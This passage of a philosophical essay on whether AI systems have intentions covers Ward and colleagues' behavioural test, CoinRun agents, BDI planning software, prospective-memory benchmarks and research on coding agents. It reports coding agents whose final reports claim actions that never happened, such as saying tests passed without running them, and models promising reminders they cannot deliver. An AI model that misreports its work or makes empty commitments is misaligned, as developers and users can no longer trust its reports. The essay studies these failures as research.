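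The minimality condition can also give the wrong answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. Studying has a value of −1, and the grades and the job are worth 10 each, so the total is 19. If she were guaranteed the grades, she would get the job too, and not studying would be worth 20. The grades therefore satisfy the inequality on their own, and she appears not to intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by adding her sense of accomplishment to the model as a further outcome and giving it the value that the grades had. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition, so the same arithmetic applies to their definition. A modeller who already knows what the student intends can always find a model that gives the right answer, but this helps less with a neural network, whose intentions the modeller is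 trying to discover.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

We can stipulate what Bob values but can't look up what a trained network values, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that needs only behaviour. An observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. If the insurer pays Bob in advance and he puts the matches away, he intended to get the money. In symbols, the system intends the outcomes Y if Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_{Y_π|W}), where M is the environment, M_{Y_π|W} is the same environment with the outcomes guaranteed, and Γ gives the policy that the system adopts in each. Y and W must again be minimal.

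The two definitions agree if the system is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximizes its own utility however someone changes its environment, and if it departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so. To prove one direction, suppose that a system changes its policy when someone guarantees the outcomes, but did not intend them by the first definition. The inequality is then false, so the new policy is worse than the old one even with the guarantee, and an optimal system would never have switched to it.

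Bob might not meet this assumption. If the insurer's letter gets lost in the post, he will burn the garage even though the money is already in his account, and an observer will conclude that he did not want the money. When a guarantee makes no difference to behaviour, we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the system does not care about the outcome or has not noticed the guarantee.

### The two coin-runners

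Ward and colleagues apply the test to both CoinRun agents. They report that when researchers placed the coin directly in front of the first agent, it carried on to the end of the level, and they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The agent trained with coins in varied places goes to the coin instead, so they conclude that this agent did intend to get it. They acknowledge that they have not checked every set of outcomes that includes the coin, which would be infeasible. They say that, strictly, the first agent's result shows only that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for running to the end.

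These verdicts are plausible, but the experiment does not quite carry out the test. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, not always in front of the agent. More importantly, moving the coin does not guarantee that the agent will get it. To guarantee that, they would have to give the agent the coin whatever it did, but getting the coin ends the level in CoinRun, so there would be no later behaviour to observe. The experiment instead shows that the coin's position affects the second agent's route but has little effect on the first's.

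Langosco and colleagues also mention that an agent trained on a fixed coin might not recognise a coin somewhere else. If so, the first agent resembles Bob with his lost letter. For this agent, it is reasonable to reply that it can hardly have been aiming for a coin it couldn't recognise, but then whether it was aiming for the coin depends on what it can represent as well as on what it wants.

If the first agent did not intend to get the coin, it might have intended to reach the end. The passable wall counts against this, since the agent kept running after it got there. The remaining possibility is that it intended to move right, which is hard to test because it already moves right. An experimenter could put the character on a conveyor belt that carried it to the right and see whether the agent stopped running. Without such a result, saying that the agent aims to move right adds little to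 saying that it moves right and avoids what would stop it.

The test is more informative when applied to another game from Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent earns reward for opening chests and each chest uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. During testing there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many it held. If it had wanted keys only to open chests, it would have stopped once it had enough, so it behaved as if it wanted keys for their own sake.

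### GPT-4 and the translation

In 2024 Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced. They described a situation to the model, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and compared the replies.

In one case, a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 told him to take the aspirin unless he was allergic. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek medical help. In another case, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user said the word, and kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. They concluded that it intended to make the user say "banana" but not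 "apple".

The test gave the wrong result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Guaranteeing that the user had the knowledge had changed the reply, so by the definition GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make C-4.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. They compare this with a man who plans to kill his uncle and, on the way, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He kills the person he wanted to kill, but not intentionally. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known what it was translating, and the word "C-4" may have led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. In that case, they say, teaching the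 user may have been intentional.

Either way, the added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and put the name of an explosive into the request. An experimenter could separate these effects by having the user mention C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name would be enough to explain the refusal, and the original result would be no evidence of an intention to teach. The other cases need similar checks because they are single exchanges, and Ward and colleagues note that a model's replies can depend on small details of wording.

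### A thermostat takes the test

The thermostat to which McCarthy ascribed beliefs also meets the behavioural definition of intention. Suppose it turns the boiler on below 20°C and off at 20°C. On a cold morning the boiler runs, the room warms up and the gas bill rises. If something else, such as a wood stove, guarantees a warm room, the thermostat leaves the boiler off, so by that definition it had been running the boiler in order to warm the room. If something else guarantees a higher gas bill, such as a rise in the price of gas, the thermostat still runs the boiler, so the higher bill was a side effect.

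The thermostat follows one rule throughout, "on below 20, off otherwise", and only its output changes. The same is true of the second coin-runner, a finished network that turns pictures into moves in the same way wherever the coin is, and of GPT-4, whose network did not change between requests. Ward and colleagues still count a GPT-4 reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. A defender of the test therefore cannot exclude the thermostat for never changing its policy without also excluding the second coin-runner and GPT-4.

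The test can even correct the first description of the thermostat's goal. A lighter held under the sensor makes the thermostat turn the boiler off while the room stays cold, and ice packed around the sensor makes it keep the boiler running in a room that is already hot. Its behaviour depends on the temperature at the sensor, which normally matches that of the room, just as the coin was normally at the end of the level. The test is good at finding which of several outcomes that usually occur together a system's behaviour depends on, which is very useful to know before using a trained agent somewhere new. But a device with a single rule can pass it, so passing cannot show that a system has made up its mind, knows what it is doing or could question its aim.

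Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural definition covers "a very broad range of systems". They answer that ascribing intent becomes more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent that maximises utility. The thermostat, whose reading a lighter can distort, would rank low by this standard. Since they claim to define only the aim with which an agent acts, the thermostat is not a counterexample, but it does show that a system needs little to have an aim if it doesn't have to meet any other condition.

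### Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

Other researchers have tried to measure the same property by degrees, whereas the test gives only a yes or no. Langosco and colleagues use a 2018 method from Laurent Orseau and others that compares two explanations of a system's movements. The first is that the system is an agent pursuing some goal, and the method considers every goal it might have. The second is that the system is a "device" that follows a fixed set of responses without a goal. The system counts as goal-directed if its movements are more probable under the first explanation.

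Langosco and colleagues tried this on a small grid, with the squares as the possible goals. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent if it always went to the square where the goal had been in training, although the goal was no longer there. The probability was only 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one path and moved at random when it started anywhere else. This supports saying that the first policy had the wrong goal, not that it had none. The calculation is close in spirit to Dennett's reason for refusing to ascribe beliefs to a lectern, since it favours ascribing a goal only when that makes the behaviour easier to predict. A thermostat might well count as a device on such a measure, because its one rule already predicts everything it does. But the method needs a list of possible goals with a starting probability for each, and Langosco and colleagues say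 that the calculation quickly becomes intractable for large environments.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a measure for investigating accidents, such as an automated car hitting a pedestrian. For each moment before the accident, an investigator calculates the probability of a collision under the car's actual policy (P), the policy most likely to cause one (P_max), and the policy least likely to (P_min). The intention quotient is (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min). It is 1 if the car's policy made a collision as likely as possible and 0 if it made one as unlikely as possible. Cano Córdoba calls the difference P_max − P_min agency, and it measures how much the car's choices could affect the probability of a collision at that moment.

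Suppose that on an open road P_max is 0.9, P_min is 0.1 and P is 0.2. The quotient is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, and the agency is 0.8. A moment later the pedestrian steps out from behind a truck, and P_max is 0.9, P_min is 0.8 and P is 0.88. The quotient rises to 0.8, which might suggest that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian, but the agency is only 0.1 because hardly anything could have prevented the collision. Weighting each quotient by its agency gives an average of 0.2, which is little evidence that the car was trying to hit anyone. If the agency is too low or the average falls in the middle, the investigator examines similar situations, such as a dry road or a pedestrian who was visible earlier.

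Unlike the test of Ward and colleagues, this measure allows for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly, perhaps because their training ended too soon or because they were balancing several goals. However, it does not by itself separate aims from side effects. Bob makes the wreck of Alice's car as likely as he can by burning the garage, so his quotient for the wreck is 1, the same as for the money. The investigator has to find a situation in which Bob could bring about one without the other, such as a day when he could easily wreck the car without starting a fire. If he leaves the car alone, his quotient for the wreck on that day is 0. Likewise, the coin-runner's quotients for the coin and for the end of the level would be equal on the training levels, however many levels anyone watched.

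Cano Córdoba also defines an agent as committed to an outcome if, from some moment on, its quotient stays high for as long as the outcome is possible but not practically certain. An agent that kept running for the end of the level would probably qualify. But the thesis models agents as policies without memory, which pick each action from the present situation alone, and the CoinRun networks work in the same way. A network switched on halfway through a level would make the same moves from there as one that had been running since the start. A driver who has decided to go to the coast keeps going partly because of that earlier decision, and nothing in the network corresponds to that.

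## Software that makes plans and keeps to them

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gave the most influential account of how an earlier decision guides a person's actions. Bratman treated intentions as parts of plans, and thought Davidson had neglected how people use plans to organise what they will do later. Computer scientists soon built programs based on this account, so we can examine software designed to have intentions.

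### What an intention adds to a desire

Suppose that on Monday the driver would like to spend Saturday at the coast and would also like to have lunch with her sister in town that day. She can want both even though she knows she can't do both. On Tuesday she decides on the coast. That settles the question, and she tells her sister not to expect her. The driver doesn't weigh up the two plans again when her sister promises to bake a cake, though she would if a storm closed the coast road. She has to work out how to get there, so she plans to charge the car on Friday. When a neighbour asks for help moving house on Saturday morning, she says no without weighing his request against the trip.

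On Bratman's theory, an intention settles a question, resists reconsideration, requires the agent to find a way to carry it out, and rules out incompatible options. Her desire to go to the coast did none of this, even if on Monday she wanted to go more than anything else. She could still, without being inconsistent, have said yes to lunch, left the car uncharged and started weighing things up again on Saturday morning.

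An intention can also settle a question that her evaluations leave open, such as which of two beaches to visit when both seem equally good to her. Davidson came to think that an intention is an unconditional judgment that an action is desirable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman objected that this view fails in such cases. If the judgment means that one beach is better than the other, she can't intend to go to either. If it means only that a beach is no worse than the other, she could intend to go to both, even though she knows she has time for only one.

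Plans of this kind are usually partial. On Tuesday she doesn't know where she will park, and she can decide that later because she has already settled the main question. Deciding early also lets her think while she is calm, take on projects that need several days' preparation, and coordinate with other people.

It is harder to explain why the driver should stick to a decision that turns out to be poor. If having decided were itself a reason to go, a foolish decision could help to justify itself. Bratman argued instead that people who keep to their plans get more of what they want in the long run. Critics reply that a habit that is good overall can still lead to a bad choice in a particular case. Bratman later adopted the view that the requirement applies to a combination of attitudes. It is irrational for the driver to intend to go, believe that she must charge the car, and not intend to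 charge it. She can fix this by deciding to charge the car or by giving up the trip.

### The Procedural Reasoning System

Keeping to a plan helps a program because reasoning takes time. If the program reconsiders everything before every step, the situation may change before it finishes calculating. *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems* (Ingrand and Georgeff, 1990) describes the difficulty of designing systems that must deliberate while events continue.

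In the 1980s, Michael Georgeff, Amy Lansky and others at SRI International, a research institute in California, developed the Procedural Reasoning System to deal with this. It kept a store of beliefs, a set of goals, a library of plans that programmers had written in advance, and a structure of intentions, meaning the plans it had adopted but not yet finished. Each plan specified what it was for, when it applied and which steps to take. A step could be an action or a further goal, and for a further goal the system would look up another plan.

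Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe programs of this type as having beliefs, desires and intentions, which represent what the agent takes to be true, what motivates it and what it has decided. The usual name is BDI. Imagine a hospital robot that carries medicines and has just received a request from ward 5. The loop that runs such an agent goes roughly like this:

1. It finds the plans that fit the latest events and its beliefs. The robot could go by the lift or by the ramp.
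2. It deliberates, which means choosing among those options. The robot chooses the lift.
3. It adds the chosen plan to its stored intentions.
4. It carries out a step of one of its intentions. If the step is a goal, such as getting to the second floor, that goal becomes a new event and the loop looks for a plan to achieve it.
5. It takes in new information, for example that the lift has broken down.
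6. It removes intentions that have succeeded or become impossible, and goes back to the beginning.

The stored plan plays much of the role Bratman gives to intentions. It persists from one pass through the loop to the next, and it leads the robot to look for means, since the robot consults the plan library for each unfinished goal. The loop above doesn't specify how a plan rules out other options. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed a filter that screens out options incompatible with existing plans before the agent spends time comparing them. A robot due on ward 5 at noon would skip a request to move linen at noon. The filter also has an override, so an emergency call could still get through.

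Some years later, Georgeff, Pell and colleagues described BDI as possibly the best known and best studied model of agents that reason about what to do.

### Choice with commitment

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque wanted to state exactly what such an agent is committed to. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), they start with choice. An agent has a goal if the goal is true in all the possible futures that the agent has chosen to pursue. They then add commitment, which says when the agent may give the goal up. In a slightly simplified notation, agent x has a persistent goal p if:

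GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and □ means "always". The formula has three parts:

- The agent has the goal that p will be true later.
- The agent believes that p is not true yet.
- Before the agent drops the goal, it must come to believe either that p is true or that p never will be.

If p is "the medicine is on ward 5", the robot keeps the goal until it believes the medicine has arrived or can never get there. It does not drop the goal merely because it finds a more attractive errand. An agent then intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having performed that action while believing it was doing so. The belief condition excludes lucky accidents, such as the robot rolling down the ramp to the right ward after its brakes fail.

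The last part of the formula also prevents the Little Nell problem, named after a heroine whom a villain ties to a railway track. In this problem, a program plans to rescue Nell, infers from its plan that she will be safe, and drops the plan because she no longer needs rescuing. Cohen and Levesque's definition rules this out, because believing that Nell will be safe later is different from believing that she is safe now.

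The definition also separates aims from side effects. Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may expect it to hurt. If she learns at the dentist's that it won't, she does not look for another source of pain, so she had no persistent goal of being in pain. This resembles the test of Ward and colleagues, but it depends on what would make the agent abandon an outcome rather than on what would make it choose another action.

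Taken literally, the definition would have the robot keep trying to deliver the medicine after the patient had gone home, as long as delivery remained possible. Cohen and Levesque therefore add a version in which the goal depends on a further condition, such as the nurse still wanting the medicine, and the agent may drop the goal when it stops believing that the condition holds. This makes the robot sensible, but someone has to list the conditions in advance, whereas the driver can give up her trip for reasons that no one had thought of on Tuesday.

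### How often to reconsider

Researchers can test whether commitment helps an agent. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot in a simulated world, both with many adjustable settings, designed to show which ways of reasoning suit which surroundings. The world is a grid on which objects and holes appear and disappear unpredictably.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version of Tileworld in which the agent scored by reaching holes before they vanished. The agent's effectiveness was the share of available points it won. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering. A bold agent finished its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsidered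 after every step.

Suppose a hole is eight moves away, each move takes one second and making a plan takes two. A bold agent, which plans once, arrives after ten seconds, while a cautious agent, which plans before every move, takes 24. If holes last for several minutes, the bold agent will fill far more of them. But if planning takes a tenth of a second and the hole vanishes after the second move, the cautious agent notices almost at once, while the bold agent walks another six squares to where the hole used to be.

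Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they abandoned hopeless plans and took new opportunities. The researchers also found that agents that kept to their plans unless something relevant happened, such as the target hole disappearing, did better than agents that kept to their plans regardless.

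The experiments support Bratman's claim that a creature with limited time can gain from not reconsidering. They also show the claim's limits, since the right amount of commitment depends on how long thinking takes and how quickly plans go out of date. If planning were instant, the argument from saved time would no longer apply. An agent might still need plans to coordinate with others, but single-agent Tileworld doesn't test this.

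### Is a stored intention an intention?

Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, proposed writing programs whose state consists of things like beliefs, decisions, capabilities and obligations, and so called it a mental state. But calling part of a program an intention does little to show that it is one. If a programmer renamed the robot's list of intentions "pending jobs", the robot would make exactly the same deliveries.

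It is more useful to ask what the entry does. An alarm clock set for seven stores an entry that lasts all night and then makes the bell ring, but the entry never prompts the clock to work out how to do something or to rule out other options. A calendar program that refuses double bookings has something like Bratman's filter, but it does not work out how to get anyone to a meeting. A BDI agent with a filter rules out conflicting options and works out how to carry out its plans. It also drops finished plans and can reconsider when circumstances change. Cummins's distinction also favours such an agent over the CoinRun network. The robot does more than execute a rule, because it stores a representation of the delivery and uses it in later reasoning.

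So if an intention is whatever plays Bratman's role, it is hard to deny that the robot has simple intentions for the future. One objection is that Bratman describes standards that planners should meet, as well as what intentions cause. If the driver plans to be in two places at once on Saturday, she has made a mistake that she would usually recognise as hers, whereas two incompatible deliveries on the robot's list are a bug for its programmers to fix. Bratman also defends these standards by appealing to what planners gain from following them. It is not obvious that the robot gains anything, or that Kinny and Georgeff's agents gained anything by collecting points that the researchers had chosen.

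This is a good objection to calling the robot irrational, but a weaker one to calling it committed. The driver rarely thinks about consistency when she refuses an invitation. For most of the week, her intention is also a mechanism that keeps her from considering some options.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an objection to Bratman's theory itself, that it doesn't explain why acting intentionally should involve plans at all, since people do many things for reasons without planning them. A critic could therefore accept that the robot has plans in Bratman's sense and still ask whether it makes its deliveries intentionally.

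### Remembering to act

Agents built on language models don't usually keep their plans in a separate list with rules for adopting and dropping them. A program sends the model an instruction, a list of tools for tasks such as reading a file or running a command, and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes text, which may include a request to use a tool. If it does, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. Since the model itself does not change between rounds, a plan can last only if it remains in the record or in another store that the program lets the model consult.

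Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a psychological test of this ability, for language-model agents. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it must choose an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decide whether any postponed task is due. Of the 81 scored tasks, some are due at a set time, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00, and others when a particular event occurs. The agent has to ask to see the clock, the email and nine other sources of information. Some tasks are announced a day or more ahead, and 11 messages cancel or change earlier tasks.

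At each step the agent chooses from a menu of real tasks and distractors, so it doesn't have to recall the tasks unaided and mainly has to judge which are due. The F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), penalises both missed tasks and wrong choices. TP is the number of due tasks the agent chose, FP is the number of tasks it chose that were not due, and FN is the number of due tasks it missed. If three tasks are due and the agent picks one of them plus a distractor, its score for that step alone is 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 40%.

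Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight set-ups, although two of these only reprocessed the results of another. The best average score was 65.1%, in a set-up where the agent could switch on a periodic "heartbeat" that prompted it to check for information. In their abstract they attribute this figure to an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but their results for individual models show that it is the average for all eight. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that set-up, the highest score of any run.

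These figures don't firmly establish the ranking of the set-ups. Qwen3-8B, the smallest of three models in the same family, scored 71.9% with the optional heartbeat and 42.0% without it, while the largest scored 48.5% with it and 51.4% without. Excluding Qwen3-8B lowers the average for the optional heartbeat to 64.1%, just below the 65.0% for agents that kept a written to-do list. All runs used the same simulated week, and each model ran once in each live set-up, so one lucky run could have decided which aid came first.

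In every set-up, agents completed at most half of the tasks that carried over from an earlier day, and at most half of those that a later message had changed. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never checked the library notices showing that the task was due. More frequent nudges helped agents find such information, but also led them to do many things that weren't due. With automatic nudges every 30 minutes, the eight models took a total of 489 wrong actions, compared with 199 with no aid.

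The to-do list raised the average score from 60.0% to 62.8%, but agents that kept one completed fewer of the tasks carried over from earlier days, 37.5% instead of 44.6%. The difference was only four tasks out of 56. The list's design may also have contributed to the drop. It could hold at most five items, and agents had to identify each task by its current menu number. These numbers changed from day to day, so a number written down one day could refer to a different task the next.

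PM-Bench tests whether an agent keeps an intention, not whether it forms one. The instructions supply every task, so the agent never has to decide that something is worth doing later. We can therefore use its score to study persistence, but not how an agent settles a question for itself.

### Giving a model a list of intentions

In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a store that looks much like the one in BDI software. Each entry records an objective, any condition for acting on it, whether it applies once or repeatedly, and the messages that support it. When something new happens, the model judges whether to act, look for more information or wait. The surrounding program removes a one-off entry once the agent has taken the relevant action, but keeps it if the agent only considered acting.

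With this store, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.0% on PM-Bench, up from 52.2% without any memory system. It missed 25% of tasks, down from 57%. An existing memory method had already reached 72.7%, so not all of the improvement depends on this design. But the underlying network was the same with and without the store, so the reliability of an agent's commitments can depend heavily on the software around the model.

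A model may also have the relevant information and fail to use it. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains conversations in which a user mentions, for instance, that his cello is in the boot of a taxi, and much later says that he has arrived, without ever asking for a reminder. Leading models answered direct questions about such facts almost perfectly, even after very long conversations, but they became much worse at bringing the facts up unprompted as the conversations grew longer.

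Dropping a goal that has already been achieved is a separate problem. In the shorter conversations, GPT-5.2 with its highest level of reasoning gave the needed reminder 98% of the time when there was no distracting request. But when the user had already dealt with the matter, it responded correctly only 44% of the time, because it tended to give the reminder anyway. An agent that met Cohen and Levesque's definition would have dropped the goal once it learned that someone had achieved it.

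### Plans, logs and reports

These tests use artificial situations and give agents their tasks. Agents that write software often state plans of their own. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined what happened to such plans in 5,851 sessions with real developers. They compared the agent's stated plan, the log of the tools it used, and its final report to the developer. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding program records the log.

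To compare them, the researchers sorted the steps into six types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then measured divergence, the share of the plan that does not appear in the log in the planned order:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Here P is the plan, L is the log, |P| is the number of steps in the plan, and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both, possibly with other steps in between. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It then reads two files and edits one, but never runs the tests. The longest shared series is "read, edit", so the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

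The average in the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log was very close to this, at 0.357. Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, but divergence made no difference to whether developers later changed the agent's code. This fits Bratman's view that plans are partial and that a sensible planner sometimes revises them. The divergence score doesn't measure weak commitment, because it is the same whether an agent reconsiders a step after finding the bug elsewhere or simply forgets it.

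The agents' final reports covered 9.4% of the logged actions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report contained only four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, even if it truthfully summarised a dozen edits, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions. The low figure therefore reflects how much the agents summarised and isn't evidence that they concealed the other actions.

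Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported claims that simple rules could not match, but this measure failed validation. When they checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, they agreed with it only 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the researchers accepted only 36%. In one case an agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. They therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. They still use its matches to count the actions that reports mention, arguing that a lenient judge could only make the reports look more complete.

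### Do reports drift back to the plan?

For sessions in which the agent departed from its plan, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated how much of the report's sequence of steps appears in the plan and subtracted how much of it appears in the log. A positive result means that the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the log. If the agent that never ran its tests reports "I edited the file and ran the tests", both steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

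In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, log and report, reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log, and the median difference was exactly zero. But reports looked relatively more like the plan as execution diverged from it. The correlation was 0.548, and it was almost as strong after the researchers allowed for the lengths of the three records. They conclude that reports reflect what the agent did when it keeps to its plan, but become more like the plan when it does not.

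Some of this rise follows from the definitions. If divergence is zero, the log contains the entire plan in order. Anything the report shares with the plan then also appears in the log, so the result cannot be above zero, whatever the agent writes. Positive results become possible as divergence increases, and controlling for length does not remove this connection. To find out how much drift is left, researchers could swap in reports from other sessions and see whether the same rise appears. If it did, the correlation would be no evidence that agents write their reports with the abandoned plan in mind.

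The hand-checked cases are better evidence that a report can describe something that didn't happen, but there are too few to say how common this is. They also don't show why it happens, and the researchers say their data do not show intent. A model may produce the expected ending to a coherent story, or rely on the plan when it summarises a long record. Whether a model can know what it was doing is a separate question from whether it kept to its plan.

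### Forgetful planners or influential text

A defender of intentions in language-model agents can point out that people forget too. Liu and Gabriel cite an estimate that failures of prospective memory make up about half of everyday forgetting. Someone who forgets to post a letter as she walks past the postbox still intended to post it. If intentions required perfect reliability, hardly anyone would have them, so a score of 65% on PM-Bench can't show that an agent is uncommitted.

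But forgetting is a failure of commitment only if there was a commitment. The woman shows other signs of one. She put the letter in her bag and chose the street with the postbox, and when someone reminds her, she doesn't have to decide again whether to post it. For a language-model agent, the corresponding evidence would be that its plan had shaped other choices before it failed to act.

A sceptic could say that a written plan is only text that influences later text. A model can produce words that resemble a commitment without having any lasting state that corresponds to them. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked models for things such as a reminder the next day. When given no tools and no description of how the system worked, four small open models promised something impossible or claimed to have arranged it in 45.9% of their replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so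 in 4.4%, though it also judged its own replies. Nothing would run again until the user wrote, so the promise could not guide any action the next morning.

Some of these failures may come from a lack of information. When the researchers told the small models that they could not act between messages, the failures fell by nearly half. But every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised a reminder without using the scheduling tool it had. A language model can write "I will remind you" without storing the plan, whereas the hospital robot adopts a plan by storing it.

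If a model's written plan remains available to it, objecting that the plan is "only text" is not enough. The robot's intention is only data, and the driver may rely on a note that reads "charge car". The sceptic needs to show that the plan has the wrong kind of influence. Almost any sentence in the record can affect what a model writes next, including a description of the weather or of a plan that someone rejected. A plan an agent is committed to should affect it differently from one it merely describes.

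Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same steps either as the plan it chose or as one it considered and rejected. Halfway through, they could offer a slightly better alternative, and later a much better one. A committed agent would ignore the small improvement only when the plan was its own, but would reconsider for the large one. PM-Bench doesn't include such a choice, and the records of coding sessions don't show what the agent would have done if another option had appeared.

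On present evidence, it is most reasonable to call a language-model agent a forgetful planner when it keeps its plan in a store, uses the plan to guide several later steps, and revises or drops it when circumstances change. Bei and colleagues' agent comes fairly close, although other people set its tasks on PM-Bench. The whole system is the best candidate for having the intention in that case, because the same model missed more than half of what it was supposed to do without the store.

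## A language model asked what it meant to say

A program can keep to a plan without being able to say what it is doing. The hospital robot stores its delivery task and works out a route, but a nurse who asked what it was doing would get no answer. A language model will answer, usually in fluent sentences that begin with "I". On Anscombe's view, the value of such an answer depends on its source. Practical knowledge does not come from observation, but a language model could give a good answer just by reading what it has already written.

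### Two identical lists

In one version of Anscombe's pump story, a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says that he is operating a pump. Asked further, he says that he is pumping water, that he is poisoning the people in the house, and that he wants them dead because this will bring world peace. Each answer gives another description under which he acts intentionally, and together they show how he thinks his means lead to his end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that his understanding of this cannot be a separate event that accompanies the pumping. Without it, he could make the same movements but would not be poisoning anyone intentionally.

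He also doesn't find out what he is doing by looking. A teacher writing on a blackboard knows what she is writing without looking at the board, but her pupils have to look. People usually know the position of their limbs without looking, too, but that knowledge doesn't put their limbs in that position. Practical knowledge, in a phrase that Anscombe took from Aquinas, is "the cause of what it understands". On a common reading, this means that the agent's understanding of the action makes it the action it is, and so sets the standard it has to meet.

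Anscombe's best-known illustration is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists are identical. Suppose the shopper's list says "butter" and he comes home with margarine. He can't fix this by changing the list to "margarine", because the mistake is in what he did. Anscombe calls it a mistake "not one of judgment but of performance". If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and he should correct it.

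A model's statement of what it meant raises two questions. One is whether the state behind the statement helped to produce the behaviour, as the shopper's list does. The other is what has gone wrong when the statement and the behaviour disagree.

### Ten carbon copies

Davidson doubted that people must know what they are intentionally doing. He described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. The man can't tell whether the bottom copies are legible and isn't confident that they are. If they are, he is intentionally making ten legible copies without knowing that he is.

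The usual reply relies on the difference between doing something and having done it. A woman can be crossing the street, and know that she is, even if she never reaches the other side. Similarly, if the copier can check his work and write out more copies, he knows that he is making ten, although he doesn't know that the first attempt will be enough. If he gets only one attempt, as in a copying contest, he doesn't know that he is making ten, but then, according to this reply, success would be too accidental to count as intentional.

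The reply works less well for a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from John Schwenkler. A man is filling one of several cisterns and knows that some are broken, but not which. His happens to be sound. He has full control of what he is doing, so he isn't filling it by accident, yet he can only say that he thinks he is filling it. This is a good reason to prefer the weaker requirement that Davidson accepted, that an agent must know what she is doing under at least one description of the action. The copier, for example, knows that he is writing. By this standard, a model that writes a poem need not know whether the poem will turn out well, but it should know something about what it is trying to write.

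### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model produces text piece by piece, so it could write a rhyming line by starting anywhere and choosing a rhyme only when it got to the end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They trained a second network to break this activity down into features, patterns that tend to become active for one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. Features for possible rhyme words were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

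Suppose the first line ends with "grab it", and the features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break. These features might only be a by-product of reading the first line, with no effect on the second. To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme the model was going to use and injected those for another word. The second line then ended differently. The same intervention at other points in the text had no effect. This is good evidence that an inner state represented the rhyme and helped cause it, which is the basic structure of Davidson's account of acting for a reason.

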